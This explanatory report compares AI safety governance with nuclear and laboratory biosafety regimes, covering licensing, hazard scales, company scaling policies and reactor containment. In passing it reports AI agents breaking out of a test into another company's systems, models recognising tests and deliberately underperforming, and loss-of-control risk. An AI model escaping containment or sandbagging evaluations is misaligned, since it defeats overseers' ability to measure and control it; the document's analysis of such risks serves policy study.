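# What AI safety governance can learn from nuclear and biological safety regimes

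## What are nuclear and biological safety regimes, and why compare AI with them?

A safety regime is the set of laws, regulators, technical standards, inspections and industry habits that govern a dangerous technology. Civil nuclear power has had one since the 1950s. The core of the regime for laboratory biology dates from 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for experiments that recombine DNA. Both regimes address roughly the same problem, which is that producing the electricity or medical research people want requires keeping something dangerous in a building where staff can mishandle it and outsiders can steal it. Researchers have studied nuclear history for lessons about AI since at least 2015. AI companies and legislators have joined them, with more urgency since July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as code,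 files and websites) broke out of an OpenAI test and into another company's systems.

### Who does what at a nuclear plant

The operator of a nuclear plant, the company or public body that runs the reactor, needs a licence from a national regulator, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the United States or the Office for Nuclear Regulation in Britain. *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) is the top-level document in the safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna. It assigns the prime responsibility for safety to the licence holder, who cannot delegate it, although designers and contractors may also have duties. Anyone who runs a plant without a licence is still responsible for its safety. The regulator needs legal powers, technical competence and money, and it has to be independent of the operator even when both are part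 of the same government.

The order of events probably matters more than the list of roles. The operator first analyses how the plant behaves normally, how it might fail and what would follow. The regulator then judges that analysis, and nobody may build or start up the plant until the regulator is satisfied. The operator repeats the analysis as equipment ages, standards change and new lessons emerge from experience elsewhere. The operator therefore bears the burden of proof, and bears it before the hazard exists.

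On reactor safety, the IAEA mainly publishes standards and gives advice. Its standards are voluntary for member states, and its review teams visit a plant or a regulator only when the government asks, according to *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, by two of the agency's advisory groups. Governments treated reactor safety as a national matter until 1986, when the Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material across borders. They then agreed the first two international safety conventions in less than a year.

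### Who does what in a laboratory

Biology has no single equivalent of the reactor licence. In the United States, oversight consists mainly of rules tied to funding and rules covering a list of organisms.

Oversight through funding begins when an investigator, the scientist who leads a project, proposes an experiment with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. An institutional biosafety committee, which the university or company itself appoints, reviews the proposal against the NIH guidelines. An institution that ignores the guidelines puts its grants at risk, and NIH describes itself as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research (NIH, 2025). The committees used to be fairly invisible, but since June 2025 the public has been able to see who sits on them. *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight With New IBC Requirements*, from the research-training provider CITI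 Program, called this change a decisive step. In August 2026 NIH announced a broader draft on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page and took comments until 19 October. According to CITI Program, the draft would extend oversight from recombinant DNA to biohazards in general, reduce paperwork for some low-risk research and strengthen the committees.

The list-based arm is law and applies regardless of who funds the work. The Federal Select Agent Program covers "select agents" (unrelated to AI agents), the pathogens and toxins that the government has listed as especially dangerous. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which describes itself as both regulator and inspector (CDC, 2026), runs the program with the Department of Agriculture. A laboratory must register before it can hold a listed organism. Officials track transfers and inspect laboratories, sometimes without warning.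 They carried out 196 inspections in 2024. Everyone who works with the organisms goes through an FBI security risk assessment. The program lists these assessments among its duties, along with inspections and incident investigations.

In July 2026 the White House changed how the government decides which experiments to restrict. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the new policy starts from what the research could lead to, rather than from a limited list of pathogens as the older frameworks did. It restricts "dangerous gain-of-function" work (roughly, experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread) and some research abroad. The policy still works through funding, and UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes a set of prohibitions on federal funding.

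A company that takes no federal money and works with an unlisted organism can therefore stay largely outside both arms of the biological regime, whereas a nuclear reactor needs a license even if it is privately funded. This makes the biological regime an awkward precedent for AI, where nearly all the money is private.

### Safety, security and nuclear safeguards

The nuclear industry distinguishes between safety, security and safeguards, which outsiders confuse. Safety is protection against accidents, such as the one at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011 after an earthquake and tsunami. Security is protection against deliberate harm. The worst case, according to the IAEA's advisory groups, is that thieves steal vulnerable nuclear material from a plant, assemble it into a bomb and set it off somewhere else. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that a government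 isn't diverting nuclear material to weapons. For example, an inspector might compare a government's declared stock of uranium with what is actually in the store. Safeguards are the only one of the three areas where the IAEA has a legal right to inspect, and only in states that have signed an agreement allowing it.

The distinction affects, for example, who decides what a plant must be able to withstand (its "design basis"). The operator works out which accidents to plan for and the regulator reviews them, but the government specifies how many attackers to plan for, what weapons and explosives they have, and how much inside help they get. Safety specialists tend to want openness, because operators can learn from one another's mistakes, while security specialists tend to want secrecy. A single measure can serve both aims, or it can serve one and undermine the other, as when a self-locking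 door that keeps out intruders also keeps out the fire crew.

AI companies use these terms more loosely. "Safety" covers nearly everything, and "safeguards" usually means the training and filters that stop a model from giving harmful answers, rather than inspections like the IAEA's.

### Frontier models and their hazards

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Today's frontier models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set these strengths are called the model weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, so the model learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Reactors offer no good parallel to this, but microbes come closer, because someone who steals a tiny sample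 can grow more.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the development of such a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to train the model on this data, which gives it general knowledge. In post-training, they refine the model with chosen examples, human feedback and problems whose answers a computer can check, alternating between adjustments and tests until it meets their specification. They then connect it to tools, filters and an interface, and release it within the company or to customers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which they cannot undo, while others keep the weights and sell access.

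Companies mostly decide for themselves how to test their models before release. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage risk as their models improved, but only a few jurisdictions had begun to make such practices a legal duty. Models, unlike reactor components, can also sometimes distinguish a test from real use, and they have become better at it, so a dangerous ability can go undetected until after release.

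Comparisons of AI with reactors and pathogens usually start from the risk of misuse for weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. Some worry that a model could help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, and in 2025 several developers added protections to new models because they could not rule this out in testing. Bengio and colleagues report that one AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a competition's software, and that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their cyber operations. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time were not capable of this, but their evidence stops before December 2025, and the break-ins of 2026 cast some doubt on that judgement.

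Weapons misuse and most cyberattacks are security problems in the nuclear sense, because a person intends the harm. Loss of control doesn't fit neatly under safety or security. It is an accident in that no person intends it, but the AI system may try one way after another around a barrier, which engineers designing a containment building for steam pressure have never had to allow for.

### What an analogy can do without close similarity

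*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about AI. Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports that paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "IAEA", "arms control" or "atoms for peace". Her search did not cover biology. She screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to include Cold War rivalry. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging substantively with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed that existing treaties cover particular uses of AI.

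She sorted the 43 by the problem they address. Some cover the early years of nuclear technology, when physicists tried to keep fission research secret and governments briefly discussed handing the bomb over to an international body. Others deal with international security, borrowing from deterrence theory or modelling races between rival developers. In one such model, spending on safety can raise the risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. A large group concerns international institutions and agreements, including the much-discussed "IAEA for AI". The newest group covers domestic safety regulation, including licensing, audits, liability and accident reporting. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic about building on proven frameworks.

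Her central finding is that the analogy is useful even where the two technologies differ. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that let people say precisely how competition over AI would differ from the Cold War. It also supplies warnings. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to cement American dominance, and a plan for AI that locks in one country's lead could meet the same reaction. The analogy also widens the range of policies that people will discuss, since serious statesmen once considered ideas that now sound utopian. Differences between the technologies can themselves provide warnings, by showing that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why.

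This seems right, with two reservations. First, the search admitted only works that draw lessons from the nuclear case, so the 43 are not a fair sample of opinion on whether the comparison is wise. Second, as Hatz herself notes, copying a policy directly requires close similarity between the two cases, even though drawing concepts, warnings and a wider imagination from the nuclear case does not. A legislator who wants to copy a licensing scheme or an inspection rule therefore still has to ask how alike AI and nuclear technology are.

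### The objections

The critics Hatz cites argue that AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is software, hard to detect and easy to move. Private firms build it; Klyman and Piliero, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), counted 51 notable models from firms and two from governments in 2023. AI also develops fast and in directions that are hard to predict, whereas the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build after the Second World War, as a historian of the IAEA points out in RWTH Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory*. And experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, with no event comparable to Hiroshima to settle the question. Horowitz and Kahn raise a practical objection in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the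 Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and draws attention away from rules for particular sectors, where governance could be effective.

Most of these objections were aimed at arms control and international agencies, and they have less force against ordinary safety regulation. Private ownership is a serious obstacle to a treaty between governments, but private companies own many American reactors and hold licences for them. Disagreement about the danger was also normal in nuclear safety, and it took Chernobyl to persuade governments that a reactor accident was an international matter. The intangibility of AI is a harder problem. Fences, radiation detectors and uranium inventories work because the hazard is an object in a place, whereas a file of model weights can be in several places at once. The speed of AI development is also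 a problem for any rule that takes years to write.

In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, an article for Time, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) accuses AI companies of invoking nuclear-scale danger while resisting nuclear-style regulation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called for a federal agency to license models above some threshold of capability. He had also complained that the European Union's AI Act would over-regulate, and said that OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply. Khlaaf considers it inconsistent to claim that future AI is dangerous enough to need a nuclear-style licence while present AI is so harmless that it needs hardly any regulation.

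She argues that nuclear engineers could never accept that split, because their discipline assumes that small failures compound into large ones. Regulators control every part of a plant, from the fuel and the software to the concrete, though none of those parts could cause a catastrophe alone. As an example of compounding, she cites the minor software bug that led to the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. If today's models are the foundations of dangerous future ones, a company that cannot control discrimination or disinformation now has no grounds for confidence that it can control anything bigger. She wants AI laboratories to adopt the nuclear industry's existing methods for hardware, software and data in high-risk uses. She does not want a general licence for AI, because AI is built from ordinary software and chips, and licensing it would reserve those basic building blocks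 for a privileged few.

The charge of inconsistency is strong, and it doesn't depend on any view about how dangerous AI will become. Other parts of the argument are weaker. Khlaaf dismissed the extinction-level danger as hypothetical, unlike nuclear catastrophe, which physicists had studied in detail as early as the Manhattan Project. An AI catastrophe still can't be calculated the way a chain reaction can, but two years later developers were holding back some capabilities because they could not rule out that these would help with biological weapons. Khlaaf also wants component-by-component rigour without the licence, but nuclear operators accept that rigour largely because they could otherwise lose their licences. It also isn't obvious what the components of a neural network are. An engineer can specify a valve and test it alone, but no one can do the same for a few million weights. Bengio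 and colleagues note that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood.

To judge whether a particular tool will work for AI, we should ask what the tool depends on and whether AI has it, rather than whether AI is like nuclear power overall. For example, a reactor licence depends on there being an identifiable operator, and frontier AI has that because so few companies can afford the training. The licence also depends on a clear moment before which the danger does not exist, which for a reactor is the start of the chain reaction. An AI model instead gains its abilities gradually over weeks of training, and its developer may already be using it internally before any outsider has looked at it.

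## Can hazards be sorted into levels with safeguards set in advance?

Laboratories and nuclear sites both use graded scales, which match protection to the size of the hazard. Under such a scale, people who study baker's yeast don't have to work in sealed suits. A scale also sets how much protection a job needs before anyone's money or reputation depends on the answer. AI companies began writing their own scales in 2023, and some proposals in Washington would have the government write one instead. The biological and nuclear scales measure different things, though people tend to cite them together as a single precedent.

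### Biosafety levels

The four biosafety levels (BSL-1 to BSL-4) come from a manual, now in its sixth edition, that CDC and NIH first published in 1984. Each level includes the requirements of the one below and adds working practices, equipment and building features.

- BSL-1 is for well-understood organisms that don't normally make healthy adults ill, such as harmless strains of *E. coli*. Staff work at an open bench, wash their hands and keep food out of the room.
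- BSL-2 is for organisms that cause moderate disease, such as *Salmonella*. The laboratory restricts entry, trains staff for the particular organism, and moves any procedure that might splash or create a fine spray into a ventilated cabinet.
- BSL-3 is for organisms that can cause serious or fatal disease when someone breathes them in, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. All open work with the organism takes place in a cabinet, staff enter through two self-closing doors, and fans draw air inwards from the corridor.
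- BSL-4 is for organisms such as Marburg virus, which often kill and for which there is usually no vaccine or treatment. Staff wear full-body suits with their own air supply, or work through gloves fixed into a sealed cabinet. The laboratory filters its exhaust air and sterilises its liquid waste.

A biosafety level describes the laboratory. Biologists rank organisms separately by risk group, which also runs from 1 to 4 and reflects how ill an organism makes people and whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, explains that a risk assessment determines the biosafety level, so the same organism can need different levels depending on the procedure, the volume and the concentration.

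*Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter from an older edition of the manual, describes an assessment for which the scientist in charge and the institutional biosafety committee share responsibility. The scientist identifies the organism's hazardous characteristics, then the activities that could expose someone to it, then how likely an exposure is to cause an infection and how severe the infection would be. The organism's risk group helps mainly with its characteristics and the severity of infection, and provides little information about the activities.

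The safeguards for HIV depend on how much of the virus is present and what people do with it. NIH puts HIV in risk group 3 because the infection is serious, but a hospital laboratory that tests patients' blood for it works at BSL-2. The virus spreads through blood rather than air, and a blood sample contains fairly little of it. The manual recommends a BSL-2 room with BSL-3 working practices for a research laboratory that grows the virus in modest amounts, and BSL-3 throughout for a plant that produces it in industrial volumes.

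The foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes the manual as advisory, not regulatory, though it notes that some people use it as regulation. It says no single document could identify every combination of risk and protection, so the manual's core principle is to assess each planned piece of work. The levels therefore provide common terms for the results of local judgement, and much of the compulsion to follow them comes from funders and committees.

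### Nuclear hazard categories

The US Department of Energy sorts its weapons laboratories, research reactors and waste stores into three hazard categories. Commercial power plants, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates, don't use this scale. An accident at a category 3 facility could do significant harm only in the immediate area. At a category 2 facility the harm could reach other parts of the site, and at a category 1 facility it could reach the public outside the site. The numbering is the reverse of the biosafety levels, where a higher number means a greater hazard.

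The sorting starts with an inventory. The department's standard lists a threshold quantity for each radioactive isotope, which engineers work out backwards from a dose. For category 2 they ask how much of the isotope an accident would have to involve to give someone 100 metres away a dose of 1 rem, which is roughly what an American receives from natural sources in three years. For category 3 the dose is 10 rem at 30 metres. A facility that holds several isotopes divides each quantity *q* by its threshold *T* and adds up the fractions. It reaches the category if

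*q*₁/*T*₁ + *q*₂/*T*₂ + … ≥ 1

If a store holds 50% of the threshold amount of one isotope and 60% of the threshold amount of another, the two fractions add up to 1.1, so the store is in the category even though neither isotope would have put it there alone. Category 1 has no threshold quantity and consists mainly of larger reactors.

Engineers can then refine the result, for example if the material is in a form that doesn't disperse easily. But they generally have to assume that filters, alarms and sprinklers do nothing. Otherwise, good protections would put a facility in a lower category, which would then justify removing those protections.

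The nuclear hazard category mostly determines how thorough a safety analysis the operator must produce. The particular protections depend on that analysis, so category 2 has no standard set of protections like the one for BSL-2. Biosafety levels specify the protections, but local people must judge which hazards call for them.

### The AI companies' levels

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but offered little practical help beyond what a search engine could. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to a limited degree.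 Anthropic did not yet define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model. It also promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what the protections could handle.

In that version a level was largely a property of the model, so people spoke of "an ASL-3 model", a confusion that separate risk groups help biologists avoid. Anthropic corrected this in October 2024 by using capability thresholds to describe what a model could do and ASLs to describe sets of protections. It also dropped its promise to define each level before it reached the one below, arguing that dangerous abilities don't naturally come grouped into levels. This is a fair point, since a model might be alarmingly good at virology and still be unable to run a computer network.

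Anthropic first used ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security around its weights and filters aimed at biological and chemical weapons. It could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold, but it had not established that it had. About a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, replacing its central promise to hold a model back until the right protections were ready with a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. One reason it gave was that competitors would continue anyway. Another was that its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, which is a more basic problem for any scale of this kind. The law that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June also emphasizes disclosure. Developers would test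 for four listed risks, publish a framework explaining how they evaluate them, and issue a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic concedes that transparency alone is not enough for advanced AI.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework began in December 2023 with four grades, from Low to Critical. The April 2025 version kept only the top two, High and Critical. A model counted as High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For example, a High model might give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. A model counted as Critical if it could open up a new route to severe harm. High models needed protections before release, while Critical models also needed them during development. This distinction is sensible because a Critical model could do damage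 while only its developer had it.

OpenAI applied these grades to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It removed persuasion, which had been on the 2023 list. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. In biology, a laboratory can't justify moving its tuberculosis cultures to a BSL-2 room by pointing out that a competitor has done so.

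### The November 2026 framework

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy outline that names no author or sponsor, proposes that AI companies no longer set the danger scale themselves. It argues that AI has no common measure of when a model becomes dangerous and no agreed protections for each level of danger. Without those, it says, regulators can't set requirements, examiners can't enforce them, and courts struggle to decide who is liable.

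The main proposal is a government hazard scale. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, would write it with the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would specify the protections for each level. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months, with an implementation plan. Federal examiners stationed inside the leading companies would then check that each model's protections matched its level. They would deal only with national security, not with content moderation or business decisions.

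The rest of the outline covers military and intelligence uses, on the grounds that the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on adopting commercial AI without rules like those for weapons. Models for high-risk missions would go through documented risk assessments and independent testing. Contractors would have to disclose known risks, the limits of their testing and significant incidents. A company that knowingly hid serious risks, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented its system could face civil liability and penalties. According to the outline, legal protections written for makers of conventional military equipment can currently shield AI companies from liability even for risks they should have foreseen.

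The outline relies on two precedents, the Department of Energy's categories and CDC's biosafety levels, and simplifies both. It describes each nuclear category as having its own required protections, but the category mainly determines what analysis an operator must do. It describes CDC as setting biosafety levels, but CDC defines them in an advisory manual and local people choose which one to apply. A binding government scale that specified protections for each level of AI would therefore be stricter in form than either precedent. That may be justified, but decades of experience with the two older scales are only partial evidence that the new one would work. The outline also puts its penalties in the part about defence, and does not explain what would happen to an ordinary commercial model whose protections fell short, or whether examiners could stop its release.

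### When the hazard becomes known

A biologist who orders a vial of tuberculosis bacteria knows roughly what the bacteria can do, because doctors have treated the disease for generations. A nuclear operator can weigh the plutonium. An AI developer has to train a model before finding out exactly what it can do, and by then the model is already on the company's computers.

Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, but failure is ambiguous. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it poorly or given it too little time, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Tools add to those abilities. A model that can only describe a cyberattack becomes more dangerous, with no change to its weights, when someone connects it to a terminal and lets it try a few thousand times.

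Biosafety offers a way to account for a model's tools, because it assesses the work as well as the organism. Connecting a model to a terminal is a bit like moving from handling blood samples to growing a virus by the litre. A scale for AI could likewise assess the combination of model, tools and users, and reassess it whenever one of them changed. This would be harder than in a laboratory, where the people who choose the procedures are bound by the assessment, whereas AI customers choose many of the procedures after release. If the developer has published the weights, it can't find out what they chose.

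The closest equivalent in AI to a plutonium inventory is the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations, and California's frontier AI law uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Developers can calculate this number before training starts, so it is a useful trigger for closer examination. But it is a poor measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation, whereas a gram of plutonium is about as harmful now as it was in 1992.

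The nuclear practice of setting a hazard level before considering protections transfers well to AI. The Department of Energy's engineers ignore the sprinklers when they set a level, and AI developers have to ignore their own protections in the same way. Otherwise a model might get a low rating because of filters that someone later finds a way around. Developers can do this by testing a version of the model that they have not trained to refuse requests, and the leading ones already do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse a system depends on the protections its developers put in place and how they test them. That is true of the final risk, which developers have to assess after they set the hazard level.

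### Starting strict

Biologists don't always know what they are handling either. Some samples come from unexplained outbreaks, and Tradeline's *Latest BMBL Edition Offers Enhanced Guidelines for Biosafety Facilities* (2022) reports that the sixth edition of the BMBL manual added risk assessment for new pathogens. The usual approach is to start strict and relax later. The manual requires laboratories to handle a close relative of a BSL-4 organism at BSL-4 until there is enough data to confirm the level or change it. NIH did something similar for the whole field of recombinant DNA. Its 1976 guidelines were severe, and it began loosening them within a few years, as experiments failed to produce the feared organisms.

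Levels can still be useful when a hazard is uncertain if the rule is to start with a strict one, and Anthropic's treatment of Claude Opus 4 shows that an AI company can follow this rule. But the strict level's safeguards must be ready in advance. Virologists who receive an alarming sample can send it to an existing BSL-4 laboratory with trained staff. Anthropic had not fully specified the protections above ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4. A company that suspects its model belongs at a level whose safeguards haven't been developed has to improvise or stop.

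Relaxing safeguards is also harder for AI. Virologists can spend years collecting data on a new virus, which remains recognisably the same even if it mutates. A frontier model may be replaced within months, so the evidence that would justify looser safeguards can arrive after the model has gone out of use. Strict safeguards also cost the developer sales, which virologists don't have to worry about while they wait for data. These safeguards have to start during training and internal use, because waiting until release is too late for a model that can attack the systems of the company testing it.

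### Who sets the levels and who may change them

In laboratory biosafety, CDC and NIH define the levels, the scientist proposes one, and a committee at the scientist's own institution reviews the choice. The committee's tie to the institution is a weakness, but it can't rewrite the manual that defines the levels. Under the AI companies' policies, the developer defines the levels, tests the model, decides which level it has reached, and can amend the definitions if it dislikes the result. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, says that in the past two years all three leading developers have either retreated from their own safety promises or found ways around them. The history of the ASLs supports this claim for Anthropic. Some of the changes were improvements, such as separating abilities from protections, but outsiders had no way to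 accept those and reject the rest.

The obvious alternative is government, but it is slow. In *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a set of slides on the manual's revision, Potts notes that the manual is not continuously reviewed and that work on the new edition began in mid-2015. That edition appeared in 2020, eleven years after the previous one, with contributions from more than 200 people. If a scale for AI took five years to revise, it would describe models that are no longer in use.

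Secrecy can also defeat the purpose of setting safeguards in advance. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who could see it. Parts of a test for bioweapons knowledge should probably stay secret, but the definitions of the levels needn't be, and developers can't prepare protections for a level without reading its definition.

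Proposals in Congress differ on who should write the safety standards. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework would have NIST develop risk-based standards, as MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the largest developers would keep writing their own frameworks, and a licensed outside verifier would judge whether these reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Developers could then change their frameworks faster, but two companies could use different scales and both pass. The bill may change, since *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan is reworking it after the Democrats won both houses. ARI's August blueprint (2026) proposes binding federal standards that the government would revise in cycles, drawing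 on industry practice, its own technical analysis and independent experts.

The Department of Energy's scale suggests a way to keep definitions of harm stable while updating the tests for them quickly. In 2011 the agency that runs the American weapons laboratories recalculated the threshold quantities using newer data on how radiation affects the body. The category 3 threshold for plutonium-239 rose from 8.4 grams to 38.6, so a new building at Los Alamos could hold more than four times as much plutonium without entering the category. The definition of harm, a dose at a distance, did not change. Congress could likewise fix the harms that define each level of AI hazard and let a technical body, independent of the developers, update the tests every few months. This approach still lacks a way to link the tests to the harms, because nobody can yet convert a model's test scores into a number of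 deaths the way a physicist can convert grams of plutonium into a dose at 30 metres.

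## What does containment mean for a reactor, a pathogen and an AI model?

The upper levels of all these scales require containment, meaning barriers that keep a hazard inside a defined boundary even after something has gone wrong. Reactor engineers and virologists use the word for fairly different things. A reactor's containment building may stand for sixty years without ever having to hold in a radioactive release, whereas people, samples and waste cross a laboratory's boundary every working day. AI companies build their containment mostly out of software, and the model inside may be better at finding software flaws than the people who wrote that software.

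### The barriers around reactor fuel

Most of the danger in a reactor comes from fission products, the radioactive fragments that remain when uranium atoms split. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, four barriers separate them from the public.

The first barrier is the fuel. Manufacturers press uranium dioxide into ceramic pellets about a centimetre long, which hold most of the fission products where they form. The pellets sit inside the cladding, a sealed tube of zirconium alloy about four metres long with a wall less than a millimetre thick. A large reactor has some 50,000 of these tubes. The coolant circuit surrounds them. It consists of a steel vessel with walls about 20 centimetres thick and the pipes that carry water in and out of it at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. The containment building encloses all of this. It is typically a domed concrete cylinder with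 walls about a metre thick and a welded steel lining that makes it gas-tight.

The four barriers seem to provide defence in depth, in which successive protections stand in the way of harm and the failure of one does not by itself cause it, but they are not fully independent. Loss of cooling is a common-cause failure, a single event that can disable several protections, and in the worst case it threatens all four. Without cooling, the fuel overheats and the cladding swells and bursts. Above about 1,200°C, the zirconium in the cladding reacts quickly with steam, producing more heat as well as hydrogen that can explode inside the building. Molten fuel can then melt through the steel vessel.

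### Testing the building

Engineers size the containment building for a particular accident, usually the sudden break of the largest coolant pipe, which would turn tonnes of hot water into steam. They calculate the peak pressure, add a margin, and call the result the design pressure.

American reactor operators test the whole containment building for leaks before it enters service and then at intervals of up to 15 years. They close every opening, pump in air to the peak pressure they expect in an accident, and take measurements for most of a day. The building is typically allowed to lose only about 0.1% of its air per day. Such a small loss is hard to measure because temperature also affects the pressure. The mass of air in a fixed volume is proportional to *P*/*T*, the pressure divided by the absolute temperature. If the air starts at 300 kelvin and cools by one degree, the pressure drops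 by 0.33%, about as much as three days of permitted leakage would cause. The operators therefore place thermometers throughout the building. They test hatches, valves and cable openings separately and more often.

A leak test stops at the accident pressure, so it doesn't show how much more pressure the building could withstand. To find out, Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, built eight scale models of containments, six of steel and two of concrete, and raised the pressure until they failed. The engineers tried to include every feature of the real buildings that might fail first and to leave out weak points that only a model would have.

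The largest model was a quarter-scale copy of the containment at Unit 3 of the Ohi plant in Japan. Its design pressure was 0.39 megapascals, about four times atmospheric pressure (Sandia National Laboratories, 2022). In 2000 engineers pumped gas into the model. The steel lining began to tear and leak at about 2.5 times the design pressure, and at 3.3 times the gas was escaping about as fast as they could pump it in. The following year they filled the model almost to the top with water and raised the pressure again. At 3.6 times the design pressure, several of the steel cables that hold the concrete in compression snapped, and moments later the wall burst.

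The other large containment models had similar margins. An eighth-scale steel model burst at nearly five times its design pressure, and a sixth-scale reinforced concrete model leaked too fast for the test to continue at just over three times. How a building fails probably matters as much as its margin. A torn lining releases radioactivity gradually and relieves the pressure, while a burst wall releases a lot at once and gives people nearby little time to leave.

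These numbers are reassuring, though the containment models were new and the engineers raised the pressure slowly, without the heat of a real accident. A real building might be forty years old when an accident fills it with steam, and hydrogen might explode inside it. Sandia therefore studied seals, hatches and weakened containments separately. Still, AI developers would envy a measured margin, in known units, between what the barrier has to withstand and what breaks it.

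### Why regulators stopped relying on the building

In the early years of civil nuclear power, the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the industry, treated the containment building as a last line of defence that would hold even if everything inside it went wrong. This was reasonable for the small plants of the time, such as Dresden 1 near Chicago, which opened in 1960 with an electrical output of about 200 megawatts. But by 1966 electricity companies were ordering reactors about five times as large.

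A reactor's size matters because its fission products continue to decay and produce heat after shutdown ends the chain reaction. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, decay produces about 200 megawatts just after shutdown and around 15 a day later. If no water reaches a core of that size, the fuel melts, collects at the bottom of the steel vessel, melts through it and begins to erode the concrete floor below. Engineers called this the China syndrome, from the idea that the fuel would melt down through the earth toward China. Steam and gases from the accident could also burst the building from inside.

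The commission's outside advisers on reactor safety pressed the point in 1966 while reviewing two large plants, Dresden 3 and Indian Point 2. The commission set up a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which reported in 1967. The task force thought a meltdown very unlikely, but accepted that if the emergency cooling failed, the containment might fail too. Regulators could no longer treat the containment building as independent of the cooling system, because a meltdown could destroy the building when the public most needed it.

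Regulators could have required a structure to catch the molten fuel, as some newer reactors have. Instead they relied mainly on preventing a meltdown, above all through emergency systems that flood the core with water if a pipe breaks. Those systems were largely unproven. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the simulated core, and the commission then held long public hearings on its cooling rules. Regulators no longer treated the containment building as a substitute for preventing an accident, but it was still worth having. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half the core melted, and the building kept nearly all the radioactivity in.

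### Cabinets, filters and drains

Biologists call the equipment closest to the organism the primary barriers. At the stricter biosafety levels, these are ventilated cabinets that enclose the work and air-supplied suits that enclose the person.

The secondary barriers are part of the building. Fans keep the pressure in the laboratory lower than in the corridor, so any leak flows inwards. Exhaust air passes through filters that catch at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across, which is roughly the hardest size to catch. Smaller particles are easier to catch because their random motion makes them hit the fibres. A treatment plant disinfects the waste water with heat or chemicals.

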